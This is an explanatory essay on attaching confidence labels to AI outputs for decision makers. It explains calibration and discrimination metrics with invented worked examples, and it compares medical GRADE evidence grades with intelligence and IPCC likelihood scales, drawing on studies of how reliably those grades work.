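# Using evidence grades and intelligence-style probability language to communicate AI confidence to decision makers

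## What is a confidence label meant to do for someone using AI?

A confidence label is a short, standard statement, attached to an AI output, of how far a reader can rely on it. It can be a percentage, a likelihood term (a word such as "likely" that stands for a range of probabilities) or an evidence grade, which rates how good the evidence behind a claim is. Professions that brief outsiders used such labels before AI systems wrote reports. Medical reviewers grade evidence on a scale known as GRADE, and American intelligence analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. A minister or police commander who receives a finding from an AI system is in much the same position as the readers of those briefings, because they see only finished prose and have neither the time nor the knowledge to redo the work.

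In October 2025 West Midlands Police wrote a report for a safety advisory group in Birmingham, which was considering whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get tickets for a match at Aston Villa. The report described an earlier Maccabi match in Britain, against West Ham United in November 2023, that never took place, and it stated this as flatly as everything else. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke (2026), recorded one interviewee's account that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had told Parliament that the force used no AI, but Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* later reported his admission that Copilot had produced the claim. The group had not seen the claim when it first advised, on 16 October, against giving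 any tickets to away fans. But its chair wanted the report to help it reconsider the question, and had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

Not all of the report's problems came from AI. It also stated as fact a figure for fans with links to the Israeli army, but Cooke found that the figure conflated several sources. Presenting a claim more firmly than the evidence allows is certainty inflation, and people did it long before AI.

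### Following right answers and doubting wrong ones

A confidence label is meant to help the reader follow AI output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is called calibrated reliance. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. The two errors rarely do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a community health worker who consults a chatbot. She may give the wrong dose if she acts on an incorrect answer. If she rejects a correct one, she falls back on her training and her supervisors, and the patient gets the usual standard of care.

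Researchers have not settled how to count these errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten compare only the AI's advice with the person's final decision. This method counts people as relying well when they already had the right answer and the AI agreed, even though the advice changed nothing. Another ten therefore ask for the person's own answer first and count only the cases where that answer was right and the AI's was wrong, or the reverse. The remaining two track whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person.

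Judging reliance by outcomes can also fault people for good decisions. Suppose an official accepts an answer that had a 90% chance of being right, and it turns out to be wrong. By the definition above she over-relied, even though accepting the answer was the right decision given what she knew. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead to compare people with an ideal decision maker who sees the same information. It splits a person's shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. A label that gives the system's average accuracy can help a reader follow it about as often as she should, but to pick the right cases she needs information that varies from answer to answer.

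### What the label is about

A label can describe the chance that the claim is true, the quality of the evidence behind it, or the system's past accuracy on such tasks. For the West Ham match, which never happened, hypothetical labels might read "very unlikely", "one AI search, no match report found" and "this tool gets nine football questions in ten right". All three could be correct at once, but the last would have reassured a reader that the match took place.

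*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of the difference between how likely a claim is to be true and how good the evidence for it is. Direct uncertainty is about the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and communicators can often express it as a probability or a range. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the underlying knowledge, and communicators usually express it as a list of caveats or a rating on an ordered scale. In a criminal trial, the probability that the accused is guilty expresses direct uncertainty, while doubts about the forensic expert's competence or the database behind a DNA match are indirect.

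Their other example is a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The chance of heads is one half, but if the person who supplied the coin may be a trickster, that figure depends on how far one trusts the assumption that the coin is fair, and that trust is hard to reduce to a number. Their example can be extended. Someone who thinks a double-headed and a double-tailed coin equally likely would still answer "one half", but with far worse grounds than someone who had examined the coin and found it fair. Examining the coin could change the first person's estimate more, which affects whether it is worth doing before placing a bet. An evidence grade can show a decision maker how much further evidence might change a probability, which a percentage alone does not show.

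van der Bles and colleagues warn against folding the two into one scale. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it judges the evidence of a link to be equally strong for both. The category carries no information about the size of the danger, and the public has often been confused by it. A single "high confidence" stamp on an AI answer invites the same muddle.

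Past accuracy fits neither heading neatly, because it is a number that describes the source rather than the claim. It is also the easiest of the three to supply, since a developer needs only a set of test questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) points out that a benchmark score gives the reader broad guidance but no information about the particular answer she is reading.

### Calibration and discrimination

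The quality of a set of confidence labels depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be right. For example, it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain (*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, 2025). Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average confidence level. A system can have either without the other. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a respondent who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect because anyone who knew this pattern could sort the answers without error, but calibration is very poor because answers given 99% confidence are always wrong.

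Take 200 answers from an AI system, each with one of three labels. The figures are invented.

| Label | Answers | Stated chance of being right | Number right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 95% | 90 | 90% |
| Moderate | 60 | 70% | 42 | 70% |
| Low | 40 | 30% | 14 | 35% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. It averages the gaps between each group's stated chance and the share of its answers that proved right, ignoring the direction of the gap and weighting each group by its share of all answers. Here the High group contributes 0.5 × 0.05, the Moderate group nothing and the Low group 0.2 × 0.05. The ECE is therefore 0.035, which means the labels are off by 3.5 percentage points on average.

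ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench* that ECE is sensitive to how the analyst groups the answers. Putting all 200 in a single group lowers the error to 0.015, because the overstatement in the High group and the understatement in the Low group partly cancel. Fixed labels provide natural groups, which is a small advantage over free-form percentages. Sample size also matters. The Low group had 14 correct answers, and luck easily accounts for the difference from the 12 expected at a true rate of 30%. But a system with a true rate of 95% would get 90 or fewer out of 100 right only about 3% of the time.

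The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 146 right answers and 54 wrong ones, which make 7,884 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher label in 5,052 pairs, and another 2,020 are ties, which by convention count half, so the AUC is 0.77.

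The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and the labels above score 0.155. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues that combining the two properties makes the score unsuitable as a pure measure of either.

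If we replace every label with the system's overall accuracy, 73%, each answer carries a past-accuracy label. The calibration error is then exactly zero, because 73% of the answers are right.

| Labels on the same 200 answers | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, moderate, low as stated | 0.035 | 0.77 | 0.155 |
| The same groups, restated as 90%, 70% and 35% | 0 | 0.77 | 0.154 |
| 73% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.197 |

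The flat label is better calibrated than the original set, but it no longer separates good answers from bad. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* makes the general point that a predictor which ignores its input and always returns the base rate is calibrated but uninformative. The middle row shows that simply restating the numbers fixes calibration completely. This improves the Brier score by less than 0.002, while losing the distinction between the groups worsens it by more than 0.04. Li and Steyvers observe that developers can often correct calibration after the fact, whereas better discrimination usually requires changes to the model or its training.

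Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that under earlier calibration measures, replacing varied predictions with their average never raises the error and often lowers it. A developer under pressure to look calibrated therefore has a reason to make its confidence labels more uniform, which should worry anyone who buys or regulates AI systems on the basis of a calibration score. They construct a measure under which reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error, but the simpler safeguard is to require a discrimination figure with every calibration figure.

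### What the two properties are worth to a reader

Suppose an official gains one unit from acting on a right answer, loses three from acting on a wrong one, and gains or loses nothing by setting an answer aside. Acting is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%. With the original labels, she acts only on the answers labeled High, gaining 90 units and losing 30, for a net gain of 60. If every answer were labeled 73%, she would act on none and gain nothing. If she had no labels and acted on all 200 answers, she would lose 16 units.

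The result depends a good deal on the stakes. If she loses only one unit for each wrong answer, she gains 104 units by using the labels and 92 by accepting every answer, so the labels hardly matter. They help most when errors cause large losses and the average answer is not quite good enough to act on.

Her arithmetic depends on calibration. Simeone shows that treating a calibrated predictor's probabilities as true is the best policy, on average, for someone with no other information. In the example, the High label was slightly inflated, so she would have expected 80 units and received 60, though her choices would have been the same. A larger error, or one that straddled the 75% line, would have changed them. The case for deliberately miscalibrating labels is weak. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that apparent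 over- or underconfidence in people can be optimal given their goals, for instance when confident errors are especially harmful. But the reader of a label usually knows the consequences of an error better than the system does, and she can add her own margin of caution only if the number she starts from is calibrated.

Li and Steyvers tested the value of discrimination on 110 people, who had to judge which colour of dot was most common in a short animation. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer with its confidence, and could then revise. Four versions of the AI were equally accurate, at 66%, and differed only in AUC. People's final accuracy rose from 67% with an AUC of 0.50 to 78% with an AUC of 0.99. People also reached 78% with a fifth AI that had the same near-perfect AUC but was right only 55% of the time. Unlike a decision maker with a single briefing, however, the participants learned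 the correct answer after every trial, so they had a hundred chances to find out how far to trust the AI's confidence.

### Four conditions

A confidence label helps only if the rating is accurate, the reader understands it as intended and acts on it, and acting on it improves the decision. Accuracy here covers both calibration and discrimination, and tests must establish whether current AI systems can provide it.

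Users can misunderstand or ignore even a perfect rating. If the official with the three-to-one stakes takes "moderate" to mean about 80%, she will act on those 60 answers too, and her total will fall from 60 units to 48. Or she may understand the word but ignore it, either because she distrusts the AI altogether or because its prose is persuasive and she is short of time.

Rejecting an answer helps only if the reader has something better to put in its place. In Li and Steyvers's model, a person whose own judgement is no better than guessing should follow the AI every time, so the AI's discrimination makes no difference to the result. In the example, 35% of the Low answers are right, so a reader who must choose and whose own guesses are right 25% of the time does worse by overriding them. If she can pass them to a specialist instead, the Low label is useful, provided the specialist's time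 costs less than the mistakes it prevents.

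## How do medicine, intelligence and climate science label uncertainty?

Medicine has the most detailed rules for grading evidence. In 2000 an informal working group set out to fix the shortcomings of the many grading systems then in use. Its scheme, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), is now the standard for medical guidelines. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists also rate evidence, by shorter rules, and they use a list of words with fixed probabilities, which GRADE lacks.

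### How a GRADE rating works

Raters start with a question that specifies the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) describes this step and opens a seven-part series that reduces GRADE to its essentials. Raters grade each outcome separately, because the same trials can give good evidence on deaths and poor evidence on quality of life if many patients never returned the last questionnaire. Reviewers search for all relevant studies and combine the results into one estimate with a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. The grade applies to this whole body of evidence rather than to any single study.

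The starting level depends on study design. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high. Observational studies start at low, because the patients who received a treatment may have differed from the others in ways that statistical adjustment cannot correct for. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes an exception for harms that only treated patients can suffer. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. Perforations rarely happen by themselves, so the figure is strong evidence even without a comparison group.

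Raters then consider five reasons to lower the rating:

- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers ran the studies may have pushed the results in one direction.
- Inconsistency: the studies' results differ widely and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question, in ways likely to change the effect.
- Imprecision: the confidence interval is so wide that its two ends support different conclusions.
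- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared. A set of small trials with industry funding should raise suspicion.

A serious concern lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two, but never below very low. Minor concerns under several headings can together lower it by one level, according to Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), training material from the main international network for medical reviews.

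Three things can raise a rating, usually for observational studies. The first is a large effect. If a treatment at least halves or doubles a risk, raters may raise the rating one level, and for a fivefold change they may raise it two. The second is a dose-response gradient, in which larger doses go with larger effects. The third is a likely bias that would have hidden the effect, as when doctors gave a drug to the sickest patients and those patients still did better. Raters must judge the studies sound before raising a rating for any of these reasons.

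Reviewers using GRADE rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low, and each level has its own standard wording. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing that a treatment "improves" an outcome when certainty is high, "likely improves" it when certainty is moderate and "may improve" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, reviewers write that they are very uncertain. None of these phrases has a probability attached.

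### Certainty about what?

The GRADE working group originally defined certainty as confidence that the estimate of an effect is correct. Taken literally, this makes little sense, since nobody expects a drug to prevent strokes in exactly 1.3% of patients. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) redefined it as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a chosen range.

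Their example is an imaginary drug that cuts the share of patients who have a stroke by 1.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.0. If the drug is cheap and safe, a panel might recommend it for a reduction as small as 0.5 points. The whole interval lies above that threshold, so certainty is high. If the drug also causes heart attacks, the panel might want a reduction of at least one point. Part of the interval lies below that threshold, so certainty falls to moderate, although the evidence about strokes has not changed.

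Costs can have the same effect. Hultcrantz and colleagues describe a heart drug that may prevent one death a year among 100 patients. Decision makers in a rich country could be highly certain that this benefit is large enough to pay for, while those in a poor country, which would have to give up much more health care to buy the drug, could be highly certain that it is not. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025) kept the threshold definition but dropped an accompanying classification of thresholds that had confused some users.

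Reviewers who follow the simplified series choose between two thresholds, asking either whether a treatment has any effect or whether its effect exceeds the smallest difference that patients would consider important.

### A worked rating

Suppose a panel must decide whether hospitals should phone older patients every week for three months after discharge. The outcome is emergency readmission within six months, and the panel judges that patients would consider 20 fewer readmissions per 1,000 the smallest important difference. The trials and their figures are invented.

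In six randomised trials, half of the 3,000 patients received the calls. Of the 1,500 patients in the usual-care group, 300 returned to hospital, compared with 240 of the 1,500 who received calls. If we treat the six trials as one for simplicity, the calls multiplied the risk by 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.93. This means 40 fewer readmissions per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 14 to 62, if 200 would have returned without the calls.

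| Step | What the raters find | Change | Rating so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | All six studies are randomised trials | | High |
| Risk of bias | In two small trials, staff knew which group the next patient would join, but the results match the other four | None | High |
| Inconsistency | The trials' estimates run from 25 to 55 fewer readmissions per 1,000, and their intervals overlap | None | High |
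| Indirectness | Nurses in every trial could book a same-day clinic visit, which the panel's hospitals do not offer | Down one | Moderate |
| Imprecision | The interval includes reductions smaller than 20 per 1,000 | Down one | Low |
| Publication bias | Public bodies paid for the trials, and every registered trial reported its results | None | Low |

The panel would therefore write that weekly calls may produce an important reduction in readmissions. If the two flawed trials had shown a much larger benefit than the four sound ones, the raters would have used only those four. If the confidence interval had included both an important benefit and an important harm, they would have lowered the certainty rating by two levels for imprecision.

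If the panel had asked only whether the calls reduce readmissions at all, it would not have lowered the rating for imprecision, because the interval excludes zero. The rating would be moderate, meaning that the calls "likely" reduce readmissions. For hospitals with same-day clinics, the rating on this easier question would be high. The same six trials can thus support a high, moderate or low rating, and a reader who sees the grade without the question cannot tell what it means. Real reviews face the same choice. In trials of steroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. As Guyatt and colleagues show, reviewers would lower the rating if they counted 10 deaths per 1,000 as the smallest important difference, but not if they counted 5.

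Several of these steps rest on judgement. A rater who thought the clinics made little difference would have left the rating at moderate. Review teams also set different limits for bias. In a review of stomach-bleeding prevention in intensive care, one serious flaw was enough to class a trial as high risk, while a review of antipsychotic drugs and fractures required three flaws out of a possible eight. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* accepts that two people can reasonably grade the same evidence differently. How often they do so needs to be tested, but the table at least lets a critic find the line on which they disagree.

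### From a grade to a recommendation

Guideline panels grade the evidence and decide what to recommend in separate steps. For the recommendation, they weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms, burdens and costs, then recommend for or against it, either strongly or conditionally. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) calls this separation the defining feature of the scheme. In its example, high-certainty evidence shows that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for one type of advanced lung cancer extends life by a few months on average, but the chemotherapy has unpleasant side effects. Patients differ on whether the extra time is worth the side effects, so a panel may recommend the treatment only conditionally.

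Strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence are rarer. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) advises that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and conditional ones when it is low, except in special circumstances. A conditional recommendation in favour of the weekly phone calls would be reasonable. A hospital with spare nurses might start calling patients, while one short of nurses could wait for better trials.

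### From Sherman Kent to the Butler Review

Intelligence analysts began discussing how to label uncertainty after they disagreed about what a phrase meant. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to run the CIA's estimates office, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay he proposed attaching a range to each phrase, such as about 75%, give or take 12 points, for "probable". In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines.

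Neither effort gave the agencies a lasting common standard. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, published before the American invasion, used confidence language without explaining it (National Intelligence University, 2024). That estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001 prompted Congress to pass a law in 2004 requiring agencies to check whether analysts properly express uncertainty and confidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203 made this a rule for analysts in 2007. Its replacement, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), contains the scale that American analysts must use.

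Military analysts at Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, according to a UK government article about their work on Ukraine. In 2005, the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). Powerbase's *Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis* links the post to the Butler Review, a 2004 inquiry into British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. PHIA is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which says the profession has more than 1,700 analysts across government. PHIA now issues the Probability Yardstick that those analysts share.

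### One word, several meanings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own likelihood scale. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines it for the scientists who write the assessments. The British figures come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). All three scales have seven steps.

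| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
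| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The American probability bands have no gaps or overlaps. Each has two names, such as "likely" and "probable", and analysts who mix the two sets of names must include a notice that paired terms mean the same thing. The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who estimates a probability of 77% must choose the band above or below, and there is no term for exactly even odds. The IPCC's bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". A statement that warming is "likely" to exceed some level therefore means the probability is anywhere from 66% to 100%.

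As a result, only probabilities between 66% and about 75% count as "likely" on all three scales. A 60% chance is "likely" on the US and UK intelligence scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. The scales disagree more near the middle, where a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale, a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale.

These differences can change decisions. The official in the earlier example should act only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. The British "likely" ends at about 75%, so she should not act on it. The American "likely" extends slightly above that, but most of its range is below. The IPCC's "likely" could mean 70% or 95%, so she would have to ask which. GRADE's "likely" would not help her, because it indicates moderate certainty and has no numerical range.

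The schemes also differ on when to use words instead of numbers. British analysts use terms instead of percentages because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure could look too precise. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that scientists give a numerical range or a full distribution whenever they have enough information. Researchers have also tested whether readers understand the words as intended.

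The scales restrict how analysts can express uncertainty. British guidance advises against wording such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because "might" implies a judgement without specifying it. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* require analysts who use probability terms outside the scale to explain what they mean. American analysts must not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. That rule discourages cautious, uniform labels like the 73% in the earlier example.

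### Rating the evidence separately

The likelihood scales cover only how probable a claim is. Each scheme has a second rating for the grounds behind it.

American analysts call this analytic confidence. It reflects the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Under the directive, an analyst must not put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rule. The analyst could instead write, "An attack this month is unlikely. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because it rests on two sources and only one had direct access." The rule exists to prevent confusion. Someone who reads "likely, with low confidence" may assume a lower probability, though the analyst has already chosen the word that matches the probability and means only that the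 basis for the judgement is weak.

However, one weakness of the directive is that it gives precise percentages for likelihood but never defines high, moderate or low confidence. The British Analytical Confidence Rating uses the same three levels and sets out criteria for them. Analysts use a standard tool to assess the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating include no counterpart to this last criterion. A judgement about a fast-moving war can rest on excellent sources and still be out of date within days, so the rating also indicates how easily the judgement may change. An accompanying written statement explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would increase confidence.

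IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding on a five-level scale from very low to very high. They base the rating on the evidence, which they describe as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement, which they describe as low, medium or high. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but the guidance allows different confidence levels for the same combination. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two descriptions and assign no confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn against reading confidence as a probability and against using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance.

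The IPCC links its likelihood and confidence scales in a way that intelligence agencies do not. IPCC authors generally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they may then omit the confidence level. A "likely" on its own in an IPCC report therefore implies solid evidence. In an intelligence assessment, the same word can rest on a single doubtful source, and readers can tell only from the confidence rating. Someone used to climate reports could easily trust intelligence briefings too much.

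Scientists have found the IPCC's uncertainty framework hard to apply. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of how IPCC authors used it in three special reports, notes that the framework had not changed since 2010 despite complaints of inconsistent use and unclear distinctions between its scales. According to *Uncertainty*, a 2022 chapter in a book on the IPCC, the panel still used both the confidence and likelihood scales that year.

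GRADE separates the two kinds of uncertainty less clearly. It reports the size of an effect, the certainty rating and the recommendation separately, but the rating itself combines imprecision, which a confidence interval already expresses in numbers, with bias and indirectness, which concern the quality of the evidence. A "low" rating can therefore mean that the trials were sound but small, in which case another trial of the same kind would help, or that they were large but flawed, in which case repeating them would not. Readers need the reasons for the rating to know which case applies.

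### Borrowing only the words

In the fields that invented terms such as "likely" and "moderate certainty", people choose the term at the end of a procedure, whereas a developer can make an AI system print one after every answer with a single line of instructions. The GRADE Working Group asks people not to claim they used GRADE unless they considered all of its reasons for raising or lowering a rating, used its definitions of the levels and described the evidence they assessed. It also discourages modified versions, because it set out to reduce the number of competing systems. An AI label that uses GRADE's four levels without its criteria adds another competing system, and readers will probably mistake it for GRADE.

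The other schemes impose similar duties on the people who give ratings. IPCC authors must write a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind each main finding. The guidance also suggests that team members write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to settle on a view and become overconfident in it. American intelligence agencies must regularly review their analysts' products against the standards, train analysts every year and report the results. An ombudsman hears complaints about bias or political pressure. These duties let a reader who doubts a rating ask who gave it and why, and they give the rater some reason to be careful.

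A minister who sees an AI answer labelled only "likely" does not know whether it means 55%, 66% or nothing in particular. She also does not know which question the system was grading, and in the phone call example, changing the question could by itself move the rating from low to high. Printing a table of ranges next to the answer would easily fix the first problem, although it would not make the probabilities accurate. Fixing the second requires including the threshold in the label.

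The work of assigning a rating is harder to replace. Under the British confidence rules, someone at West Midlands Police would have had to assess the information behind the West Ham claim, and would have found only the Copilot search.

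## Do evidence grades work in the fields that invented them?

An evidence grade can help a decision maker only if different raters would give the same evidence roughly the same grade, the grade carries some information about how far to trust the finding, and readers respond to it. Researchers have tested GRADE on all three counts, and two of them have also tested how security officials use statements of analytic confidence.

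### Agreement between raters

*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) reports a study in which 25 people rated the evidence for 16 outcomes. Ten were students of health research methods and 15 belonged to the GRADE working group. After two training exercises, each person recorded a first impression of the evidence and then rated it using GRADE's criteria. On a reliability scale where 0 means the ratings are all noise and 1 means the raters agree perfectly, first impressions scored 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the working group members. With the criteria, the scores rose to 0.66 and 0.72. The experts' first impressions were no more consistent than the students', so the procedure mattered more than the expertise. Everyone in the study had some training, so the first impressions only approximate how consistently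 people would rate evidence without the method.

Those scores are for two raters. Reliability was 0.74 to 0.80 with three raters and 0.79 to 0.84 with four. The rise closely follows the standard formula for averaging out noise, which implies that one rater working alone would score only about 0.49 to 0.56. Pairs who conferred and submitted a joint rating did no better. An organisation that wants steadier grades may therefore gain more from adding a third independent rating than from having two raters confer.

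Experienced reviewers have done worse on real reviews. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) graded three reviews from their own research centre, on a chest infection in infants, torn shoulder tendons and pain after hip fracture. Two people, working separately, rated each outcome. For the overall grade, their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.44 in the chest infection review and 0.18 in the hip fracture review. The researchers could not calculate kappa for the shoulder review because one rater gave every outcome the same grade, but the two raters agreed 58% of the time.

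Raters had the most trouble agreeing on precision, with a kappa of about 0.2 in all three reviews. They often had no accepted figure for the smallest effect that mattered, and when reviewers had not pooled the trials, they had no single confidence interval to judge. They also disagreed about the lowest grades. Some thought one study was enough for "low" and kept "very low" for outcomes with no evidence. Hartling and colleagues found it critical to set the threshold for each outcome in advance. GRADE's later guidance makes thresholds central to the rating, which may have reduced some of this disagreement.

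*Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* summarises several studies of agreement between raters. Agreement on overall grades ranged from fair to substantial, depending partly on the raters' experience. In one study it cites, imprecision was among the most consistently rated criteria and indirectness was the hardest to rate consistently, so the criterion that causes the most disagreement seems to vary with the reviews and the raters.

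A developer who uses GRADE's four levels therefore needs its criteria too, since people who used the levels without the criteria produced ratings that were mostly noise. Human grades are also an unreliable standard for judging an AI system's grades. If two experienced reviewers would grade the same evidence differently, a system that disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong. Consistency is weak evidence that a system grades well, because a system that answered "moderate" every time would be perfectly consistent.

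### Do the grades predict which findings last?

People who use GRADE associate its levels with probabilities, although GRADE itself assigns none. In *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods*, Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues (2015) asked 244 producers and users of medical reviews to give, for each grade, the minimum chance that new studies would leave the estimate substantially unchanged. The average answers were 86% for high, 61% for moderate and 34% for low, with very low fixed at zero. Producers and users gave similar figures, which suggests that both groups understand the wording in much the same way.

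The next step was to test whether graded evidence matched these figures. Researchers can rarely know a treatment's true effect, so Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, used the stability of estimates as a substitute. They tested the version of GRADE that evidence centres use in their work for a US government health agency. This version defines each grade partly by how likely findings are to remain stable over time.

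Gartlehner and colleagues took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had graded high, each with more than eight randomised trials. They pooled only the earliest trials, such as the first four or the first six, to recreate what a reviewer would have seen at that point. Thirteen professional reviewers graded the resulting 160 snapshots, two reviewers to each, without knowing what the full set of trials had found. The researchers counted an early estimate as stable if it matched the final one in statistical significance and was similar in size, using three definitions of "similar".

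| Grade | Snapshots | Expected to stay stable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | At least 86% | 71% to 76%, depending on the definition |
| Moderate | 68 | 61–85% | In line with expectations |
| Low | 51 | 34–60% | More than expected |
| Very low | 24 | 0–33% | 54% on the strictest definition |

Estimates with high grades stayed stable less often than their grades implied, while those with the lowest grades stayed stable more often. The evidence for the second finding is stronger. On the strictest definition of stability, 12 of the 17 high-grade estimates stayed stable. If the true rate were 86%, a result that low would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Of the 24 estimates with the lowest grades, 13 stayed stable. If the true rate were 33%, a result that high would occur only about 3% of the time. Both calculations treat the snapshots as independent, but many came from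 the same set of trials, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Discrimination was poor. Gartlehner and colleagues report a concordance index (another name for the AUC) of 0.56 to 0.58, barely better than chance, compared with 0.77 for the invented AI labels in the first section. The researchers could get satisfactory calibration on two of their three definitions by choosing more favourable expected rates, such as 60% for low and 33% for very low. But, as with the invented labels, this cannot improve discrimination.

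The design probably made the lower grades look too pessimistic. Every snapshot came from a question that eventually reached high-certainty evidence, so the sample left out questions where later trials only made the answer less clear. The sample also contained only randomised trials, so there were fewer differences in the evidence for the grades to distinguish. Six of the 13 raters had used GRADE for five or fewer reviews.

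In *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (2022), Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by comparing Cochrane reviews with their later updates. In 207 pairs of reviews, the odds of low or very low quality evidence rising to moderate or high were about twice the odds of moderate or high quality evidence falling to low or very low. No moderate or high rating fell to very low, while 9 of 39 very low ratings rose to moderate or high. This shows that high grades last longer, but not that the estimates behind them are more accurate. New trials can raise a grade just by narrowing the confidence interval.

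The treatment effect estimates showed no systematic difference, shifting very little on average whether the grade had risen or fallen. But the comparison included only 33 analyses whose grades rose and 16 whose grades fell. For those 16, the data were compatible with anything from a halving of the measured odds ratio to more than a doubling.

Djulbegovic and colleagues suspect that GRADE loses information when it combines different faults into one rating. They cite earlier research which found that trials with poor or unclear randomisation methods exaggerated benefits by 11%. But small trials can either overestimate or underestimate benefits, so a group of low-rated reviews need not err in a consistent direction.

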